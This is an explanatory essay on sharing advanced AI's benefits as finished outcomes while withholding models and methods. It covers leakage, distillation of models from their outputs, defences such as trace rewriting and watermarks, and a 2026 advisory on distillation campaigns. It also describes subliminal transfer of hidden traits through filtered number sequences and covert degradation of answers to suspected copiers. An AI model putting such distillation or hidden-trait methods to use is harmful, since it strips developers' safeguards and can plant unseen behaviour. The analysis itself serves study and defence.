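# Delivering the benefits of advanced AI as finished outcomes rather than transferable knowledge

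## Sharing outcomes while keeping the knowledge

Outcomes-only delivery is a policy in which the developer of a highly capable AI shares finished results, such as medicines or medical treatment, but withholds the model, the methods behind it and its explanations of how the results work. It aims to spread the technology's benefits without teaching competitors to build the same technology. The policy is part of a wider debate about how open AI developers should be, and an early statement of it came from OpenAI.

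On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenAI was a few weeks old, and its founders were giving interviews in favour of open-sourcing AI, which means publishing its code for anyone to use and change. Hassabis objected that open-sourcing was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He pointed Musk to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for counter-arguments. The thread surfaced in the court case Musk v. Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails reprints it in the issue *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

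Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered. He wrote that the blog post was about a "hard takeoff", a very fast rise of AI to overwhelming ability. In his summary, if that happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, for recruitment purposes, and Musk replied "Yup".

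Eight years later, when Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published the exchange as evidence that its mission had never implied open-sourcing artificial general intelligence. The quotation in its statement stops just before the remark about recruitment. A few lines of email, especially a one-word "Yup", are weak evidence of what the founders had agreed. But Sutskever's sentence assumes that a developer can share the benefits of AI without sharing the science, and that assumption deserves more scrutiny than either man gave it that day. Whether it holds depends a good deal on which benefit is being shared.

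### Four forms of one cure

The leading developer is the company, state or project with the most capable AI. Its lead is the time a rival would need to match its current capability. If its AI finds a cure for a disease that nobody else can treat, the developer could pass the cure on in any of four delivery forms.

The developer could publish an explanation of what the AI worked out: which molecule cures the disease, what the molecule does in the body, and how a chemist might make it. Hospitals and drug companies would then develop the drug and treat patients with it.

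The developer could share software, in this case a design program that takes a description of the disease and returns a suitable molecule. Users might receive a copy to run themselves, or the developer might offer hosted software, which runs on the developer's machines so that users see only the inputs and outputs.

It could supply a physical good, the pill. Patients swallow it and need to know no more about the chemistry than patients usually do.

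Or it could provide treatment as a service, in clinics that it runs with its own staff or machines. Patients would leave well, without taking any product home.

In practice, the categories overlap. Pills come with leaflets, and doctors explain things to the patients they treat. To tell the categories apart, it helps to ask what the recipient has at the end: an understanding of the cure, a tool that produces cures, a supply of the cure, or only better health.

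The drug company Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off of Google DeepMind, comes close to the imagined case. DeepMind made its AlphaFold systems, which predict the structure of proteins, accessible to other researchers and described them in depth in journals. Isomorphic has kept its more powerful drug-design engine, IsoDDE, to itself. It announced the engine on 10 February with what it called "a glimpse" of the capabilities (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Scientific American reported that the 27-page technical document impressed scientists in the field but gave them little help in matching the results. Three months later the company raised $2.1 billion to develop the engine further and expand its pipeline of drug programmes (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In the terms above, DeepMind shared explanations and software, while Isomorphic is keeping the program and working towards the pill. The case suggests that this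 arrangement can work for a company, but an ordinary commercial motive is enough to explain Isomorphic's choice, so it is not an example of a developer adopting the arrangement for safety.

### What can leak

Capability leakage is the time or cost a rival saves in reaching a capability because of what the leading developer releases. If a rival would need time *T* to reach a capability unaided and time *T′* after the release, the leakage in time is *T* − *T′*. Leakage in cost is calculated the same way.

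The definition applies to one capability at a time, and a sale can leak much of the ability to make a product while barely reducing the developer's lead in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival drug company would need five years to discover the cure alone, but only one year if it could buy the pill and study it. The sale then leaks four years of the ability to make this drug. If the same rival also builds AI and was eighteen months behind the leading developer before the sale, it is probably still about eighteen months behind afterwards, because the pill contains almost no information about the AI that designed it.

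Five different things can leak, and "the secret of the cure" might mean nearly any of them.

| What leaks | In the case of the cure | What a rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| The item | A supply of pills | Use of the cure until the supply runs out |
| The design | The structure of the molecule | Something to copy, with no search needed |
| The method of making it | The reaction steps and factory conditions | Production in quantity |
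| The AI's general ability | The skill of finding such molecules, for this disease and others | A shorter distance to the leading developer |
| The proof of possibility | The knowledge that a drug can cure this disease | A reason to pay for the search |

The finished item, such as a cure, hardly counts as a leak, since the developer intends to share it. A developer worried about its lead most wants to keep the general ability, because a rival that has it can find the next cure, and much else, without help.

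A product's design and production method matter more to a developer's lead in AI if the product is used to develop AI than if it is a medicine. A pill and a better computer chip are both physical goods, but a rival that learns how to make the chip has moved closer to matching the leading developer's AI. A cure is therefore a favourable example for the policy.

All four forms leak proof of possibility, which is the knowledge that something can be done, gained by seeing it done. A developer that openly treats a disease reveals that the disease is treatable. A rival that was unsure whether to fund ten years of research on it then knows that a treatment exists. Isomorphic's technical report had this effect on a small scale, because competitors learned what level of accuracy someone had reached, though not how to reach it. Outcomes-only delivery therefore cannot eliminate leakage, and the case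 for it has to be that it leaks much less than the alternatives.

### Why knowledge behaves differently from pills

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term to software and knowledge about algorithms, and pointed out that making them freely available lets more people use them at low marginal cost. The explanation of the cure is also non-rival. A thousand laboratories can use it at once, and the thousandth copy costs nothing, whereas a pill is used up in curing one patient.

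A developer also cannot take back knowledge once it has shared it. If it regrets selling a drug, it can stop further shipments, but if it regrets publishing how to synthesize the drug, people who have read the method will still have it. Hosted software falls in between, because many people can use it at once but the provider can still switch it off. Selling pills can also transfer some knowledge, since a laboratory can analyze a pill to learn the drug's chemical structure.

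Both properties make knowledge risky to release for anyone guarding a lead, but also wasteful to withhold. When patients go without a drug because the developer kept the recipe, the developer could have shared that recipe at almost no cost. Someone also has to manufacture each pill and staff each clinic, and a developer that delivers only outcomes has ruled out most of the help it could have had.

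The developer's power to stop the next shipment is also a risk for patients. Bostrom observes that a developer that can later reverse its openness has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI. Shipments of pills are at least as easy to stop. If the developer changes its mind, patients who received only pills will not have the recipe to make more.

### Neighbouring policies

Several familiar policies also hold something back, and outcomes-only delivery is easy to confuse with them.

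Under staged release, a developer puts out a weaker or more restricted version of its model, watches what happens, and then releases more until the model is fully available. Outcomes-only delivery has no release schedule, and the developer keeps the model in-house for as long as the policy lasts. This requires an internal-only model, which the developer uses but does not offer to outside users. Leading AI companies were debating this arrangement in November 2026.

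Sutskever's own thinking has moved towards releasing AI in stages. By November 2025 he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, whose declared plan had been a "straight shot", with no products until it had built an AI well beyond human ability. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the case for this plan was that staying out of the market spares a developer the "rat race" and its difficult trade-offs. But he also said that he now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because people cannot imagine powerful AI from essays and have to see it at work. He thought even a straight shot would include a gradual release. This fits awkwardly with his 2016 formula, because someone who takes the pill enjoys the fruit of the AI without seeing the AI at work.

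AI companies usually sell access to their models. Customers choose what to ask, and might ask for help building a competing AI or collect the answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Under outcomes-only delivery, the developer chooses the tasks, and outsiders never interact with the model.

The amount of money a developer gives away through profit sharing does not determine how much capability it passes on to others. A developer could share its profits generously and either publish everything or sell only finished products such as pills.

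Finally, outcomes-only delivery differs from plain secrecy because it obliges the developer to supply outcomes to others. A secretive developer might use its AI only to trade shares or build weapons. Outcomes-only delivery also leaves room for some kinds of openness. Bostrom says openness has many dimensions, including code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and a developer can be more open on some than on others. A developer that keeps its code and science to itself could still publish its goals, plans and governance rules. Bostrom thinks openness about goals and governance is generally welcome.

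### Where outcomes fit among proposals for benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is the fullest survey of ways to spread AI's gains across borders. The paper, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as any effort to help people in other countries obtain the gains from AI, economic or otherwise, and obtain them sooner. It sorts the options by what is transferred.

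The first option is to share the resources used to develop AI, namely computing power, technical talent, data, and information about training methods. States might pool computing power as they pooled funds for particle physics at CERN. The second is to share access to AI systems through applications, programming interfaces, or models that anyone can download. Ways to do this include subsidies and lower prices in poorer countries, where, by the report's figures for January 2025, a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average annual income. The third is to share financial proceeds, either from company profits or from tax revenue.

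A pill does not fit any of these exactly. It is not an input to AI development, and outcomes-only delivery is meant to avoid sharing such inputs. A patient who takes it does not get access to an AI system either. This is an advantage in one respect, because a pill works without an internet connection. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, which Dennis and colleagues identify as a limit on every approach they discuss.

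Giving people a pill also differs from giving them a share of the proceeds. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may prefer cash to goods or services of equal worth, since they can spend it on whatever they need most. This is right when the goods are for sale. But if only the leading developer can make a cure, a health ministry can use a grant to buy it only if the developer chooses to sell.

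Finished outcomes are a minor part of the GovAI report. Its closest proposals concern AI for public goods, and include prizes, advance purchase commitments, or a global fund to pay for applications in fields such as health and agriculture. People would still mostly receive software, but one model for the fund is Gavi, an alliance through which donors subsidise vaccines for lower-income countries, and a vaccine is a finished good. In an even closer precedent from the report, the United States gives other governments, including China, space surveillance data to help prevent satellite collisions, but not the sensors that collect it.

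In their shorter post, also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis compare sharing resources, access and proceeds. Sharing resources could let more countries develop their own AI, but it raises worries about the spread of dangerous technology. Sharing access is relatively tractable but needs careful governance to prevent misuse. Sharing proceeds gives recipients the most flexibility but may do little for countries that want a part in developing AI. On this comparison, finished outcomes would probably be most similar to proceeds. They spread little dangerous capability and build little local capacity, though they are less flexible than cash.

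### The argument in four premises

The case for outcomes-only delivery needs four claims to hold together:

1. The leading developer's lead is worth protecting.
2. The four delivery forms leak very different amounts of capability.
3. The forms that leak least can carry most of the benefit.
4. A developer may legitimately serve people in this way.

If all four are true, the leading developer should supply goods and services generously but keep its model, methods and explanations to itself.

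The argument for preserving a lead is mainly that it gives a developer time to make its AI safe. Bostrom imagines that making an AI controllable takes six months after the AI is otherwise complete. A developer with a long lead can do that work. In a close race, a developer that stops for six months may be overtaken by someone less careful, and the more competitors there are near the front, the likelier it is that at least one will press on without safeguards. A lead also helps when safety measures reduce performance. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind. The argument assumes that the leader would spend its time on safety. Bostrom also acknowledges that a tighter race makes it less likely that one small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI. Anyone who fears such a monopoly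 more than a careless competitor will reject the argument and want the knowledge published.

Whether the claim about delivery forms holds depends on facts about chemistry and engineering as much as AI, such as how quickly a competent laboratory can work back from a pill to its recipe, and how much a program reveals to people who can only use it. If a pill gave away nearly as much as a published paper, a developer would have no reason to prefer selling pills. The difference between forms also matters for how rivals compete. Both Bostrom and Dennis and colleagues expect rivals to race less recklessly if they will share in the benefits whoever wins. But Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing specific AI technologies narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and so draws the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A delivery form that passes on the benefit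 with little of the technology would reassure rivals without narrowing the gap.

The third premise depends on the word "most". A cure is well suited to delivery as an outcome, because a sick person chiefly wants to be healthy, and a pill can heal someone who knows no biochemistry. Other benefits consist largely of understanding something. A developer cannot teach a student algebra by handing her solved equations. The more of AI's value that is like algebra rather than the cure, the more the policy would make the people it is meant to help lose out.

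The fourth premise is moral, and it could be false even if the other three are true. Even if the policy works, so that the developer keeps its lead, rivals learn little and patients recover, those patients would still depend on a supplier that could stop providing medicines their own scientists could not reproduce or, perhaps, check. Dennis and colleagues use the term technological self-determination for a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technologies in line with its own people's values and needs, free of undue outside control. They warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be more vulnerable after a sudden withdrawal than it was before the sharing began. A defender of outcomes-only delivery must show either that some arrangement would prevent this or that people could reasonably accept the risk in exchange for the cure.

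## Answers and explanations

A published explanation of a cure can teach chemists how to make the drug. A rival can also use the text to train its own AI. AI companies worry mostly about this second use, called distillation. It works on ordinary replies to ordinary questions, and nobody at the rival company has to understand the replies.

### How one model learns from another

A rival gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or requests for code, sends them to the leading developer's model, the teacher, and stores the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, until the student is likely to produce the teacher's replies to the same prompts. The rival does not need the teacher's code or parameters. It can also train the student on records of an AI agent's actions instead of written replies.

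Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write *x* for a prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ for the tokens of the teacher's reply. Training pushes down a number called the loss:

loss = −[log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *P* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The rival adds up the loss over all its prompts. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use this loss in their experiments in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, and say this kind of training is widely adopted.

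With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1/8, that token adds 3 bits, which falls to 1 bit if training raises the probability to 1/2. A token that the student already predicted with certainty adds 0 bits, so the student learns nothing from it.

A bare answer gives the student a target only for the end of the problem, so the student has to work out the steps itself. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the answer, gives it a target for each step. The student can learn how the teacher splits a problem into parts, which method it tries and when it checks its work.

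Some services have also returned token probabilities, which show what the teacher nearly wrote. Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "Take the tablets with", and gives "food" a probability of 0.6, "water" 0.35 and "milk" 0.05. The text shows only "food". A student that gives "food" 0.9, and "water" and "milk" 0.05 each, has a loss of just 0.15 bits on that word, so the text has little left to teach it. But the student badly underrates "water". A rival that can see the teacher's probabilities can train on the gap between the two lists, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

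divergence = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *P*(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *p* is the teacher's probability. The divergence is zero only when the two lists match. In the example it is 0.63 bits, so the student's list does not yet match the teacher's.

### What the probabilities add

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this extra information. Let *X* be the prompt and the text so far, *Y* the correct next token, and *Z* the list of scores that the teacher turns into probabilities. Their measure is the conditional mutual information

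*I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) − *H*(*X* | *Z*, *Y*)

where *H* stands for uncertainty, in bits. In words, it is how much the scores reveal about the context to someone who already knows the correct next token. If the scores revealed nothing beyond that token, the measure would be zero, and the rival would be back to learning from text. So the measure covers what probabilities add to the text, and leaves out what the text gives away on its own. That is a serious limit for a developer deciding whether to publish explanations, which are text.

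Fang and colleagues trained small student models on the worked answers that come with standard datasets, with and without a larger teacher model's scores, and found that adding the scores produced uneven gains. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen student with three billion parameters from 68.4% to 73.1%. The accuracy of a Llama student of the same size, learning from a Llama teacher, fell slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3%.

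The researchers then passed the teacher's scores through a learned adjustment that keeps the correct token's score high but changes the rest to misdirect the student's training. The Qwen student fell to 71.7% on GSM8K, still better than with no teacher. The defence worked better on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, where the student dropped from 50.8% to 44.0%, below the 49.4% it reached with no teacher. The teacher lost 3.4 points.

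A developer can more simply stop returning the probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that many providers have restricted access to them. Distillation from probabilities also requires the student and teacher to divide text into the same tokens, and a rival's model may divide it differently.

### Two bits against two thousand

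A developer can't leave out the text so easily, but it can choose how much to give. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and less if the student already leans towards the right option.

If the teacher also returns a trace of 4,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the trace could in principle carry 4,000 × log₂ 100,000, or about 66,000 bits. Real text carries far less because it is more predictable. If the student's loss averages half a bit per token, the trace carries 2,000 bits, a thousand times as much as a multiple-choice answer.

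The comparison exaggerates the difference in what a student learns. Many of the 2,000 bits are choices of phrasing, and copying them makes a student sound more like the teacher without improving its mathematics. Some answers can also run to thousands of tokens without any explanation, such as a computer program or the recipe for a molecule.

Still, a small number of reasoning traces can improve a model substantially. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained an open 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, rose from 26.7% to 50%. The Gemini model that supplied the traces scored 60%.

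However, the figure of a thousand understates the work involved. The researchers collected traces for about 59,000 problems and kept a thousand that were difficult, varied and well formatted. The student reached only 36.7% when trained on a random thousand. The open model also already knew a lot of mathematics, and the traces probably taught it to use that knowledge at length more than they taught it new mathematics. A rival that already has a strong model therefore has the most to gain from a few good traces.

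Deleting sensitive content from the text may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A skill also passed between small networks in a toy experiment, where one network learned to read handwritten digits from another's outputs that had nothing to do with digits.

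The effect faded or vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If the student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. A rival that built its model independently should therefore get little from a developer's number sequences. The danger is greater for a developer that once released a model's parameters and still builds on the same base.

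### Spoiling the text for copiers

A provider could keep giving explanations but alter them so that they make poor training material. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine versions of this idea. Jiang collected a 14-billion-parameter teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, code and general conversation, altered the replies, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each altered set. The versions paraphrased the replies, mixed in wrong answers, cut replies short or removed the reasoning. The table gives the student's scores under the strongest version of each type of alteration, and the share of its own mathematics score that the teacher lost.

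| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's code | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | none |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Replies cut to 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

Only removing the reasoning made much difference, and only in mathematics. Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient. Mixing in wrong answers was an especially poor defence, since it lowered the teacher's mathematical accuracy for honest users by nearly a quarter and the student's by less than 2%. No defence made much difference for code, and Jiang suggests this is because a program contains its own reasoning.

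Deleting the working from a finished reply should not change its answer, yet the table shows the teacher's accuracy falling from 78.4% to 12.6%. The procedure seems to have lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student had bad answers to learn from as well as no reasoning, and its collapse overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning.

The experiment could also understate how well some defences work. The student was already a capable model, and Jiang compares defended students with undefended ones. If the teacher's replies taught the undefended student little, no defence could have reduced that learning by much. The teacher and student also both came from the Qwen family, which may have made copying easier.

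Ma and colleagues had more success with rewriting. Jiang's paraphraser was told to keep the content correct, and it mainly changed the wording and order. Ma and colleagues instead searched for instructions that would most harm the students' performance. A language model proposed ways to rewrite a trace, the researchers trained small stand-in students on the rewritten traces, and the students' scores guided the next round of proposals. Students trained on traces rewritten with the most harmful instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61.3% worse than those trained on the original traces. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training lowered the scores further.

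The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. But the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriting model had 120 billion, whereas a leading developer has no stronger outside model to correct its best one. It is also unclear how a serious competitor's model would respond, because the students in these tests had 3 billion parameters or fewer, although the stronger students were harmed more than the weaker ones.

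Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a hidden association that shows up in any student trained on the traces. With watermarks in a tenth of the traces, five test questions were enough to identify an eight-billion-parameter copy in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. A watermark gives the developer evidence for a lawsuit or a ban, but the copy keeps what it has learned.

Rewriting can make explanations worse for people too. In *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), Li, Pan and colleagues reduce a trace to an outline of its main steps, merge some of the steps, and have the teacher model write up the result in dense, formal and less transparent prose. They borrowed the idea from cognitive load theory, which educational researchers use to explain why badly presented lessons are hard to learn from. They still require the text to read naturally and end in the right answer. But a method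 that hinders a student model by presenting the lesson badly will probably also hinder a human student, who may be the person the explanation was for.

Whether a defence works also depends on how determined the copier is. Libon and colleagues re-examined an earlier defence and found that modest changes in what the copier could do reversed the conclusion about whether it worked. Companies now often show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, which hides useful training material. But rivals may be able to recover the hidden reasoning, and they can evade limits on access.

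### The September 2026 advisory

In a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and report that it considerably shortened development timelines and cut training costs.

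If true, this is a clear case of capability leakage. But the agencies don't quantify the time saved, and parts of the advisory are careless. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, even though they date R1's release to early 2025, before either model existed. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

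China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese open models, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It had said much the same after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the news agency AP, which covered the dispute in *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

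The companies that own the copied models have made similar accusations. Anthropic counted a combined 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, but they are also the ones with access to the records.

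The number of exchanges shows how much text a rival took, but not how much that text helped. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said the distillation claims lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that many experts doubted distillation could account for the model's abilities. Both reports came before the advisory, which gives more detail but does not settle how much of K3's ability came from other companies' models.

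A rival that distills US models can also do its own research, and distillation leaves it more money and time for that. This weakens the conclusion that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, drew from the accusations: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." His conclusion makes some sense for a model trained only to imitate, which has no obvious way to surpass the model it copies.

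The advisory recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to anyone they suspect of distillation. Companies will sometimes suspect honest users, who would then receive worse answers and have trouble finding out, because hiding the change is part of the defence.

### What people learn from an answer

Human readers learn from explanations differently. One good idea can teach them enough without thousands of examples, and they can build on it in directions its author did not consider. Two mathematical results from 2026 show how much it matters whether an answer comes with its reasons.

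The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how the map stretches space near each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes the original. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

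On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a three-variable map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable. Monash Lens quotes his casual one-line post in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map is easy to check by computing the determinant and then finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. Quantum Calculus, in *Jacobian conjecture solution*, printed the formula with short code that verifies it. Also on 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result with a proof-checking program.

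Within a day anyone could know that the conjecture was false, but they could not learn from the formula why this map worked or how anyone might have thought of it. Mathematicians began working out the reasons themselves. By 21 July, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) had appeared on Terence Tao's blog, What's new. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but they could not explain the coefficients.

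The outcome resembles what a policy of giving answers without explanations would produce, although nobody in this story was keeping a secret. In the terms of the table about the cure, the formula disclosed the item and its design, along with proof of possibility, since mathematicians learned that an AI could help settle a question this difficult. It gave rivals little help in building an AI that could do the same, and it gave other mathematicians little help with the next problem until they had worked out some explanations themselves.

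The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in October, and the disproof came with an explanation. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition can be met in three ways, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but according to the hypothesis the number of steps must still grow exponentially with *n*.

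On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a proof that a computer could check. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). To simplify a proof, a reader has to see which parts of it are needed, which is impossible with only a verdict of "false". The simpler proofs then help others, including people who would never have got through the original.

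Explanations help rivals too, but perhaps less than one would expect. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so OpenAI's explanation saved Anthropic essentially no time on that result. The explanation may have saved a laboratory without such a model years of work on the theorem, but it hardly brought that laboratory closer to having one.

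### Publishing results from a private model

OpenAI has tried this kind of sharing on a larger scale. In August 2026 it published solutions to ten problems, each open for a decade or more, with 249 pages of manuscripts from a model that was still private (Channel Insider, *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*, 2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026).

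The manuscripts gave mathematicians arguments to read, correct and extend. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI included code that lets a computer check the proof for about 45% of the manuscripts. But outsiders could not ask the model their own questions or have it explain a difficult passage. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so people working on other problems got no solution to study.

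Rivals also learned about the model from the release. Mowshowitz reported that most of the problems took only a single prompt, which gave a competitor that had been planning elaborate teams of AI agents for this kind of work a reason to invest in a stronger model instead. By describing the work, OpenAI showed rivals that such results were possible and hinted at the method, apart from anything they could learn from the proofs.

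The manuscripts are also potential training material, but there are not many of them. If they average 10,000 tokens each, they total about 7 million tokens, less than 1% of the billions that the agencies allege Chinese companies took. A finished proof also tends to leave out the false starts and changes of plan that a reasoning trace may record. And OpenAI chose the problems, whereas a company that distils a public model can ask it about whatever the company's own model does badly.

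### How much withholding explanations protects a lead

Withholding explanations protects a developer's lead in AI less than limiting how many questions it answers. If the developer sells answers without explanations to anyone, a rival can still collect millions of them, and for code the answers may be all the rival needs. Publishing a few hundred results, even fully explained, gives the rival's model far less to learn from. A developer that has already closed its model to outsiders and picks its own problems therefore gains only a little more by leaving out the explanations.

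How much an explanation helps a rival AI developer depends partly on its subject. A proof about polynomials is of little direct use to someone building an AI, but an explanation of a cheaper way to train one would give them the improvement itself. It could shorten the leading developer's lead by months even if no rival trained a model on the text. A developer that cares about its lead in AI and not about drug profits therefore has good reason to withhold the training method, but little reason to withhold the chemistry of a cure.

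Token probabilities and full reasoning traces are easier to give up. Few patients, doctors or mathematicians need a record of every word the model considered, and a clear explanation would usually serve them better. Token probabilities and traces also add the most to a rival's training for each question the rival asks. A developer could provide explanations written for people and withhold the traces, although a rival's model will always learn something from a good explanation too.

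Going further and providing only bare answers removes much of what makes an answer useful. A doctor who knows that a drug works, but not what it does in the body, can't easily predict how it will interact with a patient's other medicines. An engineer can build from an unexplained design, but will struggle to adapt it when a material runs short. People can sometimes check a result without learning the method, as they did with the Jacobian map, but they still have to go back to the developer for the next result.

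## Software

A program can keep solving problems without further help from its developer. A hospital that receives an explanation of one cure can treat one disease, but a hospital with the design program from the earlier example can enter a second disease and get a second molecule. Rivals would also want that ability, and how much of it they get depends on the form in which the developer delivers the program.

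Programmers write source code in a human-readable language such as C++, with names and comments that explain its parts. A compiler turns the source code into machine code, the instructions a processor follows. Companies that sell programs usually ship only the machine code, and providers of hosted software ship no code.

| Form | What a rival gets | What users can do if the provider withdraws |
|---|---|---|
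| Source code | A working copy, with the method in readable form | Run it, repair it and adapt it |
| Compiled program | A working copy, with the method in a form that is hard to read | Run it, unless it has to contact the provider to start; repair it with difficulty |
| Hosted software | No copy, only the program's responses to the inputs the rival tries | Keep the outputs they have saved |

A rival can copy some programs from their responses alone. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office appeared within days of each other in October 2026. Small game developers also complained of clones whose makers had never looked at the original code. This kind of copying works when a program is laborious to build but everyone can see what it should do, and it works less well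 when the difficult part was a discovery. A rival that sees a hosted program return good molecules learns little about how the program finds them, although it may be able to train a model on the outputs.

### Working back from the finished program

Decompilation is the reconstruction of source code from machine code. It is difficult because compiling discards comments and usually most names, and rearranges much of the rest. Hobbyists decompile old video games to run them on new machines, modify them or find glitches. According to the administrator of decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists followed each other's progress, even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years.

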